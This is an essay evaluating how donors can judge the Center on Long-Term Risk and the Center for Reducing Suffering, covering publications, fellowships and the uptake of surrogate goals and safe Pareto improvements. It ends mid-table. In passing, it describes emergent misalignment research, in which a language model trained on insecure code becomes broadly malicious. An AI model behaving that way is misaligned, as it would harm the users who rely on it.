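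A cheaper option is for each organisation to pay a few critics for a few days each. Someone like Soares could read CLR's research, including the unpublished part if he agreed to keep it confidential, and write a two-page review naming the lines of work he considers dead ends and saying what result would change his mind. CLR would publish the review with its reply. Donors would then have a specific disagreement to examine, and the following year they could see which side the evidence had favoured, although they still would not know whether expected suffering had fallen.

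## Publications, citations and unpublished research

Outsiders judging CLR's research have to begin with what it has published. A publication count shows how many pieces staff finished and released. If a journal or conference accepts a paper, a few referees thought it sound and new enough for that venue. A citation means that a later author found the work worth mentioning, whether to build on it, disagree with it or fill in background. Forum votes and comments come from people who happened to see a post and reacted to it.

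Referees can assess this research without thinking about suffering. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Publications* page lists a paper by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton for the 2023 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. They modelled computer programs that can inspect one another and can commit to revealing private information only under certain conditions. They proved that, given some assumptions, such programs can reach efficient agreements that secrecy would otherwise prevent. A referee can check that proof without considering whether anyone will build AI systems with these abilities.

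### Twelve publications in 2021

In its review of 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists twelve staff publications. Nine appeared on internet forums, two on CLR's own blog and one at two NeurIPS workshops. Judging by their titles, four concern conflict or cooperation. In one of these, the workshop paper, Julian Stastny and five co-authors studied algorithms that learn to cooperate. These algorithms tend to fail when there are several cooperative outcomes and the agents disagree about which is best. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated significantly more, though the more reliably an agent cooperates, the easier it can be to exploit. The other three are an overview of CLR's work on multi-agent systems, a paper on a statistical problem in strategic settings, and a post on how AI developers might coordinate to prevent conflict.

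Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote six of the remaining eight, mostly about AI forecasting and how to reason well. They include a post on what AI could do with a trillion times more computing power, and another on why economic growth is a poor guide to when powerful AI will arrive. The last two are Alexander Lyzhov's post on trends in computing power and Jia Yuan Loke's case studies of self-governance in risky technologies.

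So CLR's output for the year depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Number for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Staff publications on conflict or cooperation that a venue accepted | 1 |
| Staff publications on conflict or cooperation | 4 |
| All staff publications | 12 |
| The same, plus publications by summer fellows and grantees | 20 |
| The same, plus 2021 work that appears only on CLR's *Publications* page | 25 |

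Dividing CLR's 2021 budget by these numbers gives a cost per publication of anywhere between $73,000 and $1.83 million.

The five extra pieces in the last row include *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, which shares its name with one of the two current research agendas of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Oesterheld was a graduate student with a scholarship from CLR's fund, which may be why the review left his paper out. A donor who relied on the review's lists would have missed what now looks like one of the year's most important papers for CLR. The dates do not quite match either, since CLR elsewhere dates two of the twelve to December 2020.

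There is a good argument for counting the forecasting posts as work on s-risks. If AI capable of locking in astronomical suffering is five years away, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) should probably experiment on today's language models and talk to the companies that make them, but if it is forty years away, building up an academic field may do more good. A better forecast could therefore redirect everything CLR does, while another paper on bargaining would improve only one part of it. In its 2022 appeal, CLR also presents its general research as a reason to donate, mentioning decision theory, AI timelines and extraterrestrial civilisations among the topics that should interest donors who care about the long-term future in general.

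The argument is weaker for a donor who gives specifically to prevent s-risks. Many people forecast AI, and CLR can read their work for free. Its own forecasts help with s-risks only if they are better than the available ones or cover questions that others neglect. CLR wrote that its forecasting in 2021 had increased its understanding and seemed to have been well received by the wider community, but it did not name any decision that changed as a result. The number of such decisions would be a more natural measure than the number of posts.

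The count of twelve also depends a lot on the writing habits of Kokotajlo, who left for OpenAI early in 2022. If a colleague with equally good ideas had been in his place but written less, 2021 would have looked half as productive.

### Aliens and AI conflict

Two results from 2022 show that forum engagement can have little to do with an organisation's priorities. Most of CLR's research effort went into AI conflict, and Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni published a series of posts on when technical work can reduce it. The series attracted little engagement, although the question is central to CLR's mission. Tristan Cook's model of expanding alien civilisations attracted a great deal of engagement on two forums.

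Audience size is probably part of the explanation. In a made-up example, 4% of 5,000 forum readers curious about aliens vote for one post, and half of the 100 readers who follow research on AI conflict vote for another. The post on aliens gets 200 votes and the post on conflict gets 50, even though the second impressed a far larger share of the people who could judge it. Engagement also depends on how much readers need to know beforehand and how much there is to argue about, which is a lot for a model with adjustable assumptions about aliens.

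The poor response is still some evidence that the series fell short. CLR chose the Alignment Forum and LessWrong because much of its target audience, AI safety researchers and people who think about the long-term future, could see the posts there. If those readers saw the series and had nothing to say, CLR had at least failed to start a discussion. A strong response to the aliens model, however, does not show that CLR chose its topics well. Low engagement from the target audience is therefore more informative than high engagement from a general one.

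The most useful responses in 2022 were private. Outside researchers commented favourably on drafts of the series, and advice from individual alignment researchers sometimes led CLR to shift its attention to other areas, which vote counts would not have recorded.

### How well citations and referees identify good research

Citations are harder to collect than votes, and researchers have tested them on a large scale as indicators of quality. For *In Which Fields Are Citations Indicators of Research Quality?*, Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2023) used grades from the British government's periodic assessment of university research, in which expert panels judged articles for originality, significance and rigour. They compared these grades with field-adjusted citation counts for 87,739 journal articles in 34 subject areas. The correlation was positive in every area, ranging from about 0.1 to about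 0.5. No field had a citation count above which every article was excellent. Some of the panels could also look at citation data, so their grades were not entirely independent of citations.

To see what these correlations are worth, take two articles from the same field and guess that the more cited one is better. If citations and quality both follow bell curves with correlation *r*, the guess is right with probability

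$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 this is 67%, and with 0.1 it is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin.

NeurIPS, the conference whose workshops accepted CLR's 2021 paper, has tested its peer review in a similar way. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* and concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Reviewers' scores correlated with citations seven years later among the rejected papers, but not among the accepted ones.

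This suggests that acceptance is decent evidence that a CLR paper is competent, but weak evidence that it is outstanding. It also makes annual comparisons unreliable for an organisation that submits only a few papers. If CLR submits two papers a year and each has a 50% chance of acceptance, venues will accept both in a quarter of years and neither in another quarter, even if the quality of the work stays the same.

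Citations are probably less useful for judging s-risk research than they were in the British study, which compared articles with others from the same large field. If only a few dozen people work on a subject, one researcher who writes three follow-up papers can change which article looks most important. Comparisons between CLR's own topics are also misleading. Thousands of people publish on training language models and might cite CLR's papers on emergent misalignment, but very few publish on safe Pareto improvements.

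### Research that stays private

All of these measures miss work that nobody outside the organisation can read. CLR leaves much of its research unpublished because it thinks drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful. It has acknowledged that this makes it difficult to review its progress in public.

However, some of the research is unpublished only because it is unfinished or has not been written up. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), at the end of 2022 Kokotajlo and his former colleague Emery Cooper had many ideas that they had not yet written up, and much of the work on AI conflict was unfinished. The "selected output" for that year includes an unpublished Google Doc. A donor might admire CLR for withholding papers out of caution but worry if nobody had got round to writing them, and an outsider cannot tell which is true of a given missing paper.

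Caution about publishing also changes what a publication count measures. Suppose a team finishes six pieces of research on sensitive topics and six on harmless ones each year, and publishes one of the sensitive pieces and five of the harmless ones, for a total of six. If it switches to three sensitive pieces and nine harmless ones, and publishes the same share of each, it will publish eight a year on average. Its published output will rise by a third because it has moved away from the subjects it considers most dangerous.

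Such an organisation is easy to misread. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from 2022, describes CLR's approach as "Foundational game theory research". Someone from CLR replied that staff worked on a variety of things, including malevolent actors and AI forecasting, and that much of their recent work on cooperation was not yet public. Both the description and the reply were reasonable given what each side knew. The only item under "Malevolence" on CLR's list of selected publications is still the essay from April 2020, and a reader cannot know whether CLR has done important private work on malevolent people since then or very little.

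CLR could reduce this problem without releasing anything sensitive by reporting each year how many internal papers it had finished, how many outsiders had read them, and how many it was withholding because of their content. Its parent organisation once reported some of this. In *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, the forum version of CLR's plans for that year, it said it had circulated nine internal articles and working papers among participants in its research workshops.

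### The communication guidelines

CLR's caution dates back to at least 2019, when *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* set out rules for people who write about s-risks or suffering-focused ethics. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote it for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and for CLR, which then had a different name. They mainly feared that a reader might combine three beliefs: that the future will contain more bad than good, that one should act on one's own calculations even when almost everyone disagrees, and that one should take such ideas literally. Such a reader might try to cause human extinction or obstruct efforts to prevent it.

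The guidelines ask authors to

- write about practical ways to reduce s-risks, without dwelling on how bad the future could be overall;
- present opposing views fairly, including some of the best arguments against their own position;
- promote cooperation and compromise;
- use vivid descriptions of suffering only where they are essential, and put them in context.

Authors can discuss riskier material in documents they share with other researchers but don't post publicly online. If cooperation and honesty conflict, they should choose honesty.

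Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, worked with EAF and wrote a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019), for organisations concerned with existential risk. He asked them to acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and not to imply that caring about the long-term future just means preventing extinction. Several prominent organisations endorsed his guidelines, including 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

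EAF's reasons are serious. An attempt to cause extinction would be an atrocity, and Vollmer and colleagues argued that it would probably fail or backfire, and so might increase suffering. They also expected that a reputation for extremism would make the field lose access to AI safety researchers, donors and talented recruits. Even a small chance of inspiring violence could outweigh the benefit of another essay on why the future might be terrible, particularly since many already exist.

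Knutsson (2019), a former researcher at the organisation that became CLR, objected strongly to the guidelines. He thought that they suppressed legitimate philosophical views, and that the people behind them had promoted them out of public sight. In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that EAF might not have received the money without the guidelines. Neither organisation answered his questions about this. He also reported that an EAF director had asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. He did not attribute malicious intentions to anyone at EAF and acknowledged that he lacked conclusive evidence for some of his concerns.

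The published documents support part of his account. Open Philanthropy wrote on its *Effective Altruism Foundation* grant page that work on future suffering "could be counterproductive" without careful communication, and that it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on goals that people with different values share. EAF expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. This does not prove that the money was conditional on the guidelines, but it does make the grant weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy thought highly of the research.

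EAF published both sets of guidelines at the end of 2019 and admitted that it should have done so sooner. One commenter on the announcement called the exchange lopsided, because people focused on suffering had to present arguments against their own values, while the other side only had to mention risks it should have cared about anyway. EAF replied that the two documents contained fairly similar requests, and that balanced arguments would persuade more people.

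The guidelines have mixed effects on outside scrutiny. A published argument is easier to evaluate when its author includes the best objections. But when authors circulate a paper privately, they choose its critics, and people who strongly disagree with the whole approach may never see it.

### CRS and its readers

The same commenter wondered whether two organisations might be better, one concentrating on s-risks and the other promoting suffering-focused views. CRS, which began the following year, does both, but it fits the second description much better than CLR does. Finding readers is part of CRS's aim, so its publications and their circulation are closer to what it is trying to achieve.

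The Center for Reducing Suffering (2024) reported a productive year. Teo Ajantaival made a book of his essays on minimalist axiologies, which are theories of value that recognise only the absence of bad things as good. Knutsson published an essay on population ethics and co-wrote an introduction to suffering-focused ethics with Magnus Vinding. The center also added audio versions of its research to its website. It gave away 250 copies of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* at one conference in London and more than 100 books at another. In all, it distributed thousands of books, including digital copies.

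A year later, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS, 2025) reported new essays and a Substack newsletter, where it had begun to post weekly. Its larger projects were behind schedule. In 2024 CRS had planned to publish Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose* during 2025 and to launch a video course on s-risks early that year. By the end of 2025 the book was in its final edit and due out in early 2026. CRS did not mention the course in its plans for 2026. Such delays are common with ambitious books, and they are not a serious failing in an organisation that had only three people for most of that time.

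The number of books given away is a weak measure even for an organisation that wants readers, because people at conferences take free books and leave them on a shelf. If a fifth of those 250 copies were read to the end, and one in ten of those readers then did something differently, five people would have changed what they did. That could still be excellent value for the price of the books, but to judge this CRS would need to know who the five were and what they did.

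CLR thinks making s-risks more prominent could be harmful, while CRS gives away thousands of books, many of them about suffering and s-risks, and planned in 2024 to promote them through online advertising. CRS would see a thousand new readers as progress, but CLR might worry about them. The disagreement is partly one of degree, since CLR also publishes a beginner's guide, and Baumann, who wrote the book that CRS handed out in London, sits on CLR's board. Because online advertisements can reach anyone, CRS could report the books it hands out at conferences separately from those it promotes through advertising. Donors who share CLR's worry could then count only the conference books.

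## People trained, hired and placed

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wants more people to work on s-risks, and since 2020 it has run a summer fellowship in which a few people research the subject under supervision, usually in London. According to its *Summer Research Fellowship* page, the main purpose is to help fellows develop their careers, and useful research is a bonus. The programme's success therefore depends mostly on what fellows do afterwards.

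### The figures by year

For the first fellowship, the Center on Long-Term Risk received 67 applications and made 11 offers. All eleven people accepted, though two of them postponed until 2021. CLR said it had made at least four hires and two grants "as a direct result". The later figures are patchier:

| Year | Summer fellows | Other programmes and contacts | Hires CLR reported from the fellowship |
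|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | Individual calls | At least 4 |
| 2021 | 14 | Two seminars of about 15 people, over 70 calls and meetings | 3 |
| 2022 | 9 | Two introductory fellowships of 7 people, a retreat for 33, over 150 calls and meetings | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | Career calls | None mentioned |
| 2025 | 4 | An introductory course, career calls | 1 |
| 2026 | 8 | 15 mentees on three research projects | Too early to say |

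The fellowship also ran in 2024. Jesse Clifton, who became CLR's executive director in 2023, said progress on community building was slow that year because the staff responsible had left and uncertain funding delayed their replacement. More staff left in 2024 and 2025.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) roughly doubled its calls and meetings between 2021 and 2022, but called its progress in 2022 "very similar" to the year before, which it had described as modest. It estimated that of the 150 or more people it had spoken to, perhaps five to ten (about 3% to 7%) could become really valuable members of the community. If CLR is right, the number of conversations matters much less than who those five to ten people are, and nobody could identify them yet.

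In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had a record number of applications but its smallest group of fellows. It kept the group small on purpose, to protect the quality of mentoring and to hire only people it was confident in. A donor would judge the year very differently depending on which number they used. CLR's choice seems reasonable for an organisation that was losing supervisors, but neither number shows whether it was right.

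The total for 2026 also doesn't show a mismatch between what the fellows were working on and where the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) needed people. CLR wrote that very limited capacity was holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements, but only one of the eight fellows was working on them, with a mentor from outside CLR. Six were working on the personas of language models, and one on broader strategy. CLR responded with a four-week online course in August, which it also used to test possible recruits. The number of those recruits it hires to work on safe Pareto improvements will be more informative than the number of summer fellows.

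Some people and projects appear in more than one count. Rory Svarc received a grant from CLR's fund in 2020 and was a fellow in 2021, and Nisan Stiennon did the same a year later. Tristan Cook's model of alien civilisations and the 2021 workshop paper on cooperation both began as fellowship projects, so adding CLR's training record to its publication record counts them twice.

### What the surveys measure

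After its 2021 fellowship, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked participants whether they would recommend the programme to a friend with a similar background. CLR reported an average score of 9.9 out of 10 among those who responded, all of whom also gave the top mark when asked if they were glad to have taken part. It did not report how many of the fourteen participants responded. If ten did, and the other four would each have given a 6, the average for the whole group would be 8.8.

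Even a full set of answers would measure only satisfaction. Fellows in London now usually earn £4,925 a month, work with thoughtful people and choose projects that interest them. They could sincerely recommend the fellowship to a friend even if it made no difference to their careers. Suppose the chance of an average score above 9 is 90% if the fellowship leads to useful work that would not otherwise have happened, and 80% if it is merely enjoyable and instructive. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so someone who thought it 50% likely that the fellowship leads to such work should move to 53%.

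Good scores are also common in this kind of programme. ERA, which ran a fellowship on existential risk, reported an average of 8.4 out of 10 for satisfaction with the knowledge participants gained. CLR's surveys are more useful for comparing its own programmes. In 2022 the summer fellows' recommendation score was 9.5, against 8.6 for the shorter introductory fellowship. Participants in the introductory fellowship gave it 7.7 when they compared it with an ideal one, which is helpful for redesigning it.

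CLR once asked about the counterfactual, when guests at its 2022 retreat estimated how valuable the event had been compared with what they would otherwise have been doing. The typical answer was 8.1 times as valuable (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few enormous answers). However, the same guests put the likelihood that they would like to come to a similar event the next year at only 75.7%. People who really thought the retreat was worth eight times their normal work should be keener to return. Perhaps a first retreat is worth much more than a second, since guests only need to meet each other once, or perhaps the 8.1 figure mostly reflects how much they enjoyed the event.

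None of these surveys has a comparison group. CLR turned down 56 of its 67 applicants in 2020, and it could have asked those who came closest to getting in what they were doing two years later. That comparison would overstate the fellowship's effect, because CLR presumably picked the people it thought most likely to do well. Drawing lots among the borderline applicants would remove this bias, but the sample would still be too small. A study needs about 80 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share who go on to work on s-risks, and the six summers in the table had 54 fellows altogether.

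CLR could learn more by asking all applicants, before it makes any decisions, what they will do if they are rejected. Two years later, it could check whether the rejected applicants did what they had said. If most of them went into s-risk work anyway, that would be a reason to doubt that the fellowship makes much difference. The answers would be useful even with twenty people, because CLR could follow up on each surprising case.

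### How many of the three hires count?

Three of the fellows from 2021 took permanent jobs at CLR. The fellowship accounts only for those who would not have joined otherwise, and CLR has not published an estimate of how many that was. It acknowledged that year that its influence on people's career decisions was hard to assess because it did no systematic evaluations.

Even the right number of extra hires would leave out two things: how valuable their work was, and what everyone involved would otherwise have done. Suppose a fellow takes a job that would have gone to a runner-up. Write *v* for the value of the fellow's work at CLR and *v′* for what the runner-up would have achieved there. Write *w* for what the fellow would have achieved elsewhere, and *w′* for what the runner-up now achieves elsewhere. The difference the hire makes is

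$$\Delta = (v + w') - (v' + w)$$

The value of a hire depends heavily on how good the other candidates were. With invented values of 10 for *v*, 8 for *v′*, 5 for *w* and 4 for *w′*, the hire adds 1 unit, although the fellow's work at CLR is worth 10. If the fellow would have achieved 7 elsewhere instead of 5, the hire makes things worse by 1 unit. If there was no runner-up in the original example and the job would have stayed empty, *v′* and *w′* are both zero and the hire adds 5 units.

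A commenter on Clifton's review quoted CLR as saying it was surprised by the number of good applications for the 2023 fellowship, and asked whether a lack of talent was really the main problem. Clifton replied that talent and funding were both important constraints. Strong competition for the fellowship suggests that runners-up for entry-level posts may be nearly as good as the people who get them. It is much weaker evidence about senior posts, which need someone who already understands s-risks, and CLR has had trouble keeping people in those posts.

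CLR also notes that most of the researchers it hired over the past four years had been summer fellows. It would see the same pattern whether the fellowship trained people well or taught them nothing and only served as a long job interview. Watching someone do research for two months is a much better test than talking to them for an hour, and choosing better staff is a real benefit, but a smaller one than turning people who would otherwise have done something else into s-risk researchers.

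Niels Warncke is probably the best individual case for the larger claim. He says the fellowship was the first time he seriously engaged with s-risks. He then joined CLR, where he now leads empirical research, and became a lead author of the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious much more generally. Someone that new to s-risks is less likely to have joined CLR without the fellowship. Although he might have done similar research on language models elsewhere, and CLR chose his testimonial for a page that recruits future fellows, a detailed history like his is more persuasive than an average of 9.9.

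### CRS's courses

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) trains people more briefly and in larger numbers. Its first online fellowship on s-risks was for people already committed to reducing suffering effectively and familiar with effective altruism, according to *Announcing a New S-Risk Introductory Fellowship*. CRS scheduled the second, a six-week programme, for February 2026. In its appeal to donors for that year, CRS said the programme would support new researchers and strengthen the community, but did not say how many people had completed the first round or what they had gone on to do.

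The entry requirements make later success harder to interpret. If a graduate starts working on s-risks, the commitment that qualified them for the course may explain it just as well as the course does. The Center for Reducing Suffering's other course, *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics*, ran in July and August 2026 with about 50 to 60 places and was also open to people just starting to explore the subject. If one of these newcomers changes direction, the course is more likely to be the cause, though fewer of them probably will.

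That single course had room for about as many people as CLR's fellowship took in the six summers in the table. However, it required 21 to 27 hours of reading and discussion, while a two-month fellowship at CLR takes more than 300. Participants could earn a certificate by attending at least five of the six sessions and meeting the other requirements. CRS could use the certificates to count how many people completed the course, but not to find out whether it changed their plans.

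A donor who supports both organisations could also count some people twice by adding their participant numbers together. On its page for the *CLR Fundamentals Program*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) recommends CRS's fellowship to people interested in s-risks beyond CLR's own priorities. The combined total would count a newcomer to the field who took both programmes as two participants. Posts by Roy-Stang of CRS show that in early 2026 CRS surveyed people interested in reducing suffering. If it repeats the survey, it could ask which programmes each person attended, in what order, and what they were doing before the first one.

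### Alumni who work elsewhere

Some of CLR's fellows have gone on to respected organisations outside the field. In 2022 CLR gave as examples ARC and Redwood Research, which both work on AI safety, as well as Rethink Priorities and Longview. It added in a footnote that it had not systematically assessed whether it had made a significant difference to these people's careers. It listed these moves among the reasons why people who care about the long-term future in general might donate, and did not claim that the moves reduced s-risks.

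The effect of CLR's alumni on s-risks depends on what they do in their jobs that someone else would not. If a former fellow at a grantmaker funds a project on s-risks each year that any of her colleagues would have turned down, that is a success for s-risk reduction, and CLR could find out about it by asking her. If another former fellow runs the same experiments at a safety laboratory that any other good engineer would, his time at CLR has contributed nothing specific to reducing s-risks. His work may still reduce them if AI safety research does so in general, but then the laboratory's other engineers deserve the same credit.

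Daniel Kokotajlo's career is harder to classify. He left CLR for OpenAI in 2022 because he was mostly forecasting AI, which he said "benefits from being in a lab", and he later founded the AI Futures Project. The project is still influential enough that the Center for AI Safety's widely read newsletter covered its new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in summer 2026 (*AISN #77*).

As an employer, CLR lost its most prolific writer when he left, though he kept collaborating with former colleagues and mentoring summer fellows. His later influence would count as a success for s-risk reduction if it led people to take precautions against the worst outcomes that they would otherwise have neglected. So far there is little sign that CLR sent him to OpenAI with that aim, or that he had it himself when he went. He was already a forecaster and found a better place to forecast. On that reading, most of his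 later work is neither a gain nor a loss for CLR's mission, however valuable it may be for other reasons.

Mia Taylor's case shows how quickly a placement record can go out of date. She was a fellow in 2022, joined CLR that year and became its research director in early 2025. That August she left for Forethought, another research organisation. Taylor (2025) explained in *Summer Update 2025* that she expected to do more good by working on other priorities for the long-term future, largely because her ethical views differ from CLR's and are not suffering-focused. She planned to stay in touch with people working on s-risks and to look for ways to contribute.

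Taylor's departure is only weak evidence about the quality of CLR's work, because someone with different values could think the research excellent and still prefer another cause. But it suggests a limit to what training can achieve. CLR's fellowship is open to people who do not strongly prioritise s-risks, and they may learn a great deal, do good work for a few years and then leave for reasons that training would not change. CLR might reasonably accept that, since Taylor led its research while it developed two new agendas. Donors, however, should not assume that everyone CLR hires will stay for a whole career.

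### Counting years instead of people

Other fellowships report much the same outcomes as CLR. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, an announcement by the AI company Anthropic, reports that over 80% of its first group of fellows produced papers and more than 40% joined the company full-time. CLR hired at least four people from its first fellowship, a similar rate if all of them were among the nine participants. These rates are impressive, but a company that selects very able people, pays them and offers some of them jobs should expect papers and hires whether or not the programme improves their abilities. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was even more selective than CLR in 2020, taking 27 fellows from about 300 applicants.

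The growth of such programmes also changes what CLR's hires could otherwise do. MATS Research, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, offers fellows in its autumn 2026 round $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. People who choose CLR over MATS give up good mentoring and a route into AI safety. This means *w* in the formula above has probably risen, so a hire must now be more valuable at CLR to make the same difference.

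80,000 Hours has probably thought about measuring placements for longer than anyone else in this community, because its whole purpose is to change people's careers. It used to track "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". When its advice led someone to change their career plans, staff scored the change by how much extra good they expected from it, usually at 0.1, 1 or 10, and then added up the scores. This was better than counting people, but staff came to think that the best changes were worth far more than ten ordinary ones, so the scale undervalued them.

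Suppose, for example, that a programme has 200 changes that score 0.1, 30 that score 1 and 5 that score 10, for a total of 100. The next year it produces 200 more of the smallest changes but one fewer of the largest, and its total rises to 110. If each of the largest changes is actually worth 100, the true total has fallen from 550 to 470. The programme appears to have improved by 10% although it has become about 15% worse, so its managers have a reason to repeat the mistake. CLR would face this problem if only five to ten of its 150 conversations matter.

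80,000 Hours later moved to "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", a unit based on how many extra years of work people do at the height of their careers, with later years counting for less. Adjusting for impact still requires someone to guess how much good the work does, and for s-risks they could even be wrong about whether it does good or harm. The years themselves are easier to count, and they vary among people who each appear as one hire in CLR's annual reviews. Taylor spent about three years at CLR after her fellowship. Daniel Tan, the only fellow CLR reported hiring in 2025, may have stayed for less than a year, because he began a sabbatical at another organisation the following May and the move may become permanent. Tristan Cook, a fellow in 2021, was running CLR four years later.

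## Uptake by AI companies: surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

CLR's research can prevent conflict between AI systems only if their developers use it. In one of its two agendas, CLR proposes safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the best known of which is the surrogate goal. Tobias Baumann, who later co-founded CRS, described surrogate goals in 2017, so AI companies have had almost nine years to take up the idea.

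### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business dispute. Bob leaves some of his decisions to an AI agent. His competitor Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he withdraws from the local market. If the agent refuses, Alice may carry out the threat, which would waste her money and hurt Bob.

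A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives their agent so that others have something else to threaten. Suppose Alice could threaten to spend $100 on adverts hostile to Bob. Bob can make his agent care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses and she goes through with it, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose that the adverts would make Bob lose 100, that withdrawing would make him lose 20 and Alice gain 20, and that Alice loses 5 if she carries out either threat. The agent gives in 90% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses.

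| | Threat of adverts | Threat to burn money, agent gives in 90% of the time | Threat to burn money, agent gives in 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's expected loss from giving in | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Bob's expected loss from threats carried out | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's expected gain | 17.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

With the surrogate goal, the expected harm from threats that Alice carries out falls from 10 to 0, and she is no worse off. The outcome in the last column is even better for Bob but unstable, because Alice expects only 7.5 from threatening to burn money and 17.5 from threatening adverts, so she will go back to the adverts. If the agent gave in more often than before, say 95% of the time, Alice's expected gain would rise to 18.75, and Bob might start to receive more threats. The agent therefore has to give in exactly as often as before.

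Alice also has to accept the substitution. In the middle column she has no reason to prefer one threat to the other, and might stick with adverts out of habit. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but then if Alice never notices the surrogate goal, the agent will respond to her real threats differently from how Bob wanted. CLR's version instead makes the surrogate threat a little cheaper for Alice. If burning 4 works as well as spending 5 on adverts, her expected gain is 17.6, just above the 17.5 she could get otherwise.

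This works only if Alice believes that the agent really cares about burnt money. She has reason to doubt it, since Bob would benefit from an agent that only pretended to care.

Surrogate goals are relevant to s-risks. A powerful AI system might threaten to create suffering on a huge scale because another system, or its makers, would want to prevent it. If the threat were aimed at a harmless surrogate, nobody would suffer when it was carried out. Surrogate goals only reduce the harm done when bargaining fails. They don't make anyone less greedy, and threats may be as common as before.

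### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalise the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They imagine players who each send a representative to play a game for them. By default, the players would tell their representatives to do their best. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players could agree on different instructions, such as to ignore some strategies or value the outcomes differently, that are guaranteed to leave nobody worse off.

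DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026, gives a broad definition. Let *p* stand for the strategies the agents would originally have used, *P* for all the possibilities under consideration, and *f* for a change to those strategies. With *u* for an agent's payoff, *f* is an SPI if

$$u_i(f(p)) \ge u_i(p) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } p \text{ in } P$$

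The word "safe" refers to "every *p*". Nobody needs to predict how the bargaining would have gone or agree on what a fair result would be.

According to DiGiovanni, the Demand Game in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper is something like a surrogate goal on both sides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) gives a newer example that builds on Chicken, where two drivers each choose whether to dare or swerve. In this version the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second 0. The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so would never concede in the ordinary game.

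No deal to share the gains will satisfy both drivers if each is confident that the other will swerve. Each then expects a payoff of 5, but the two payoffs never add up to more than 8.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is for the drivers to play on paper first. Each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices together. Beforehand, they commit to turning each possible result into particular real actions and payments:

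| Choices | Payoffs in the original game (first driver, second driver) | Payoffs with the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first driver writes "dare", the second really concedes, and the first gives back 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they dare for real with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each driver gets −2 on average.

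Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same choice on a different scale and should play as they would have before. A driver who was sure of getting 5 still expects 5, and no result is worse for either driver. The argument relies on the assumptions that nobody chooses an option that is always worse than another, and that people play games with the same structure in the same way.

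In another kind of SPI, agents renegotiate after bargaining fails. DiGiovanni describes two AIs negotiating over which values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get its way. Both could commit to keeping these demands but fighting for control without the device if the talks fail. They would still fight, but both would prefer this to the device being triggered.

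The commitments have to be believable. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs based on promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions. A goal inside a neural network is probably much harder to check.

Agents may also disagree about which SPI to use, since some SPIs favour one side. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made SPIs available in far more games, but it also tended to make choosing between SPIs harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other. This could bring back the kind of dispute SPIs were meant to avoid.

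### A ladder of uptake

A company might do anything from discussing one of these ideas once to implementing it in a working system. The table lists six levels of uptake and the evidence that would establish each. A model specification is a document in which a company describes how its models should behave.

| Level of uptake | Evidence that would establish it | What CLR and its collaborators have reported |
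|---|---|---|
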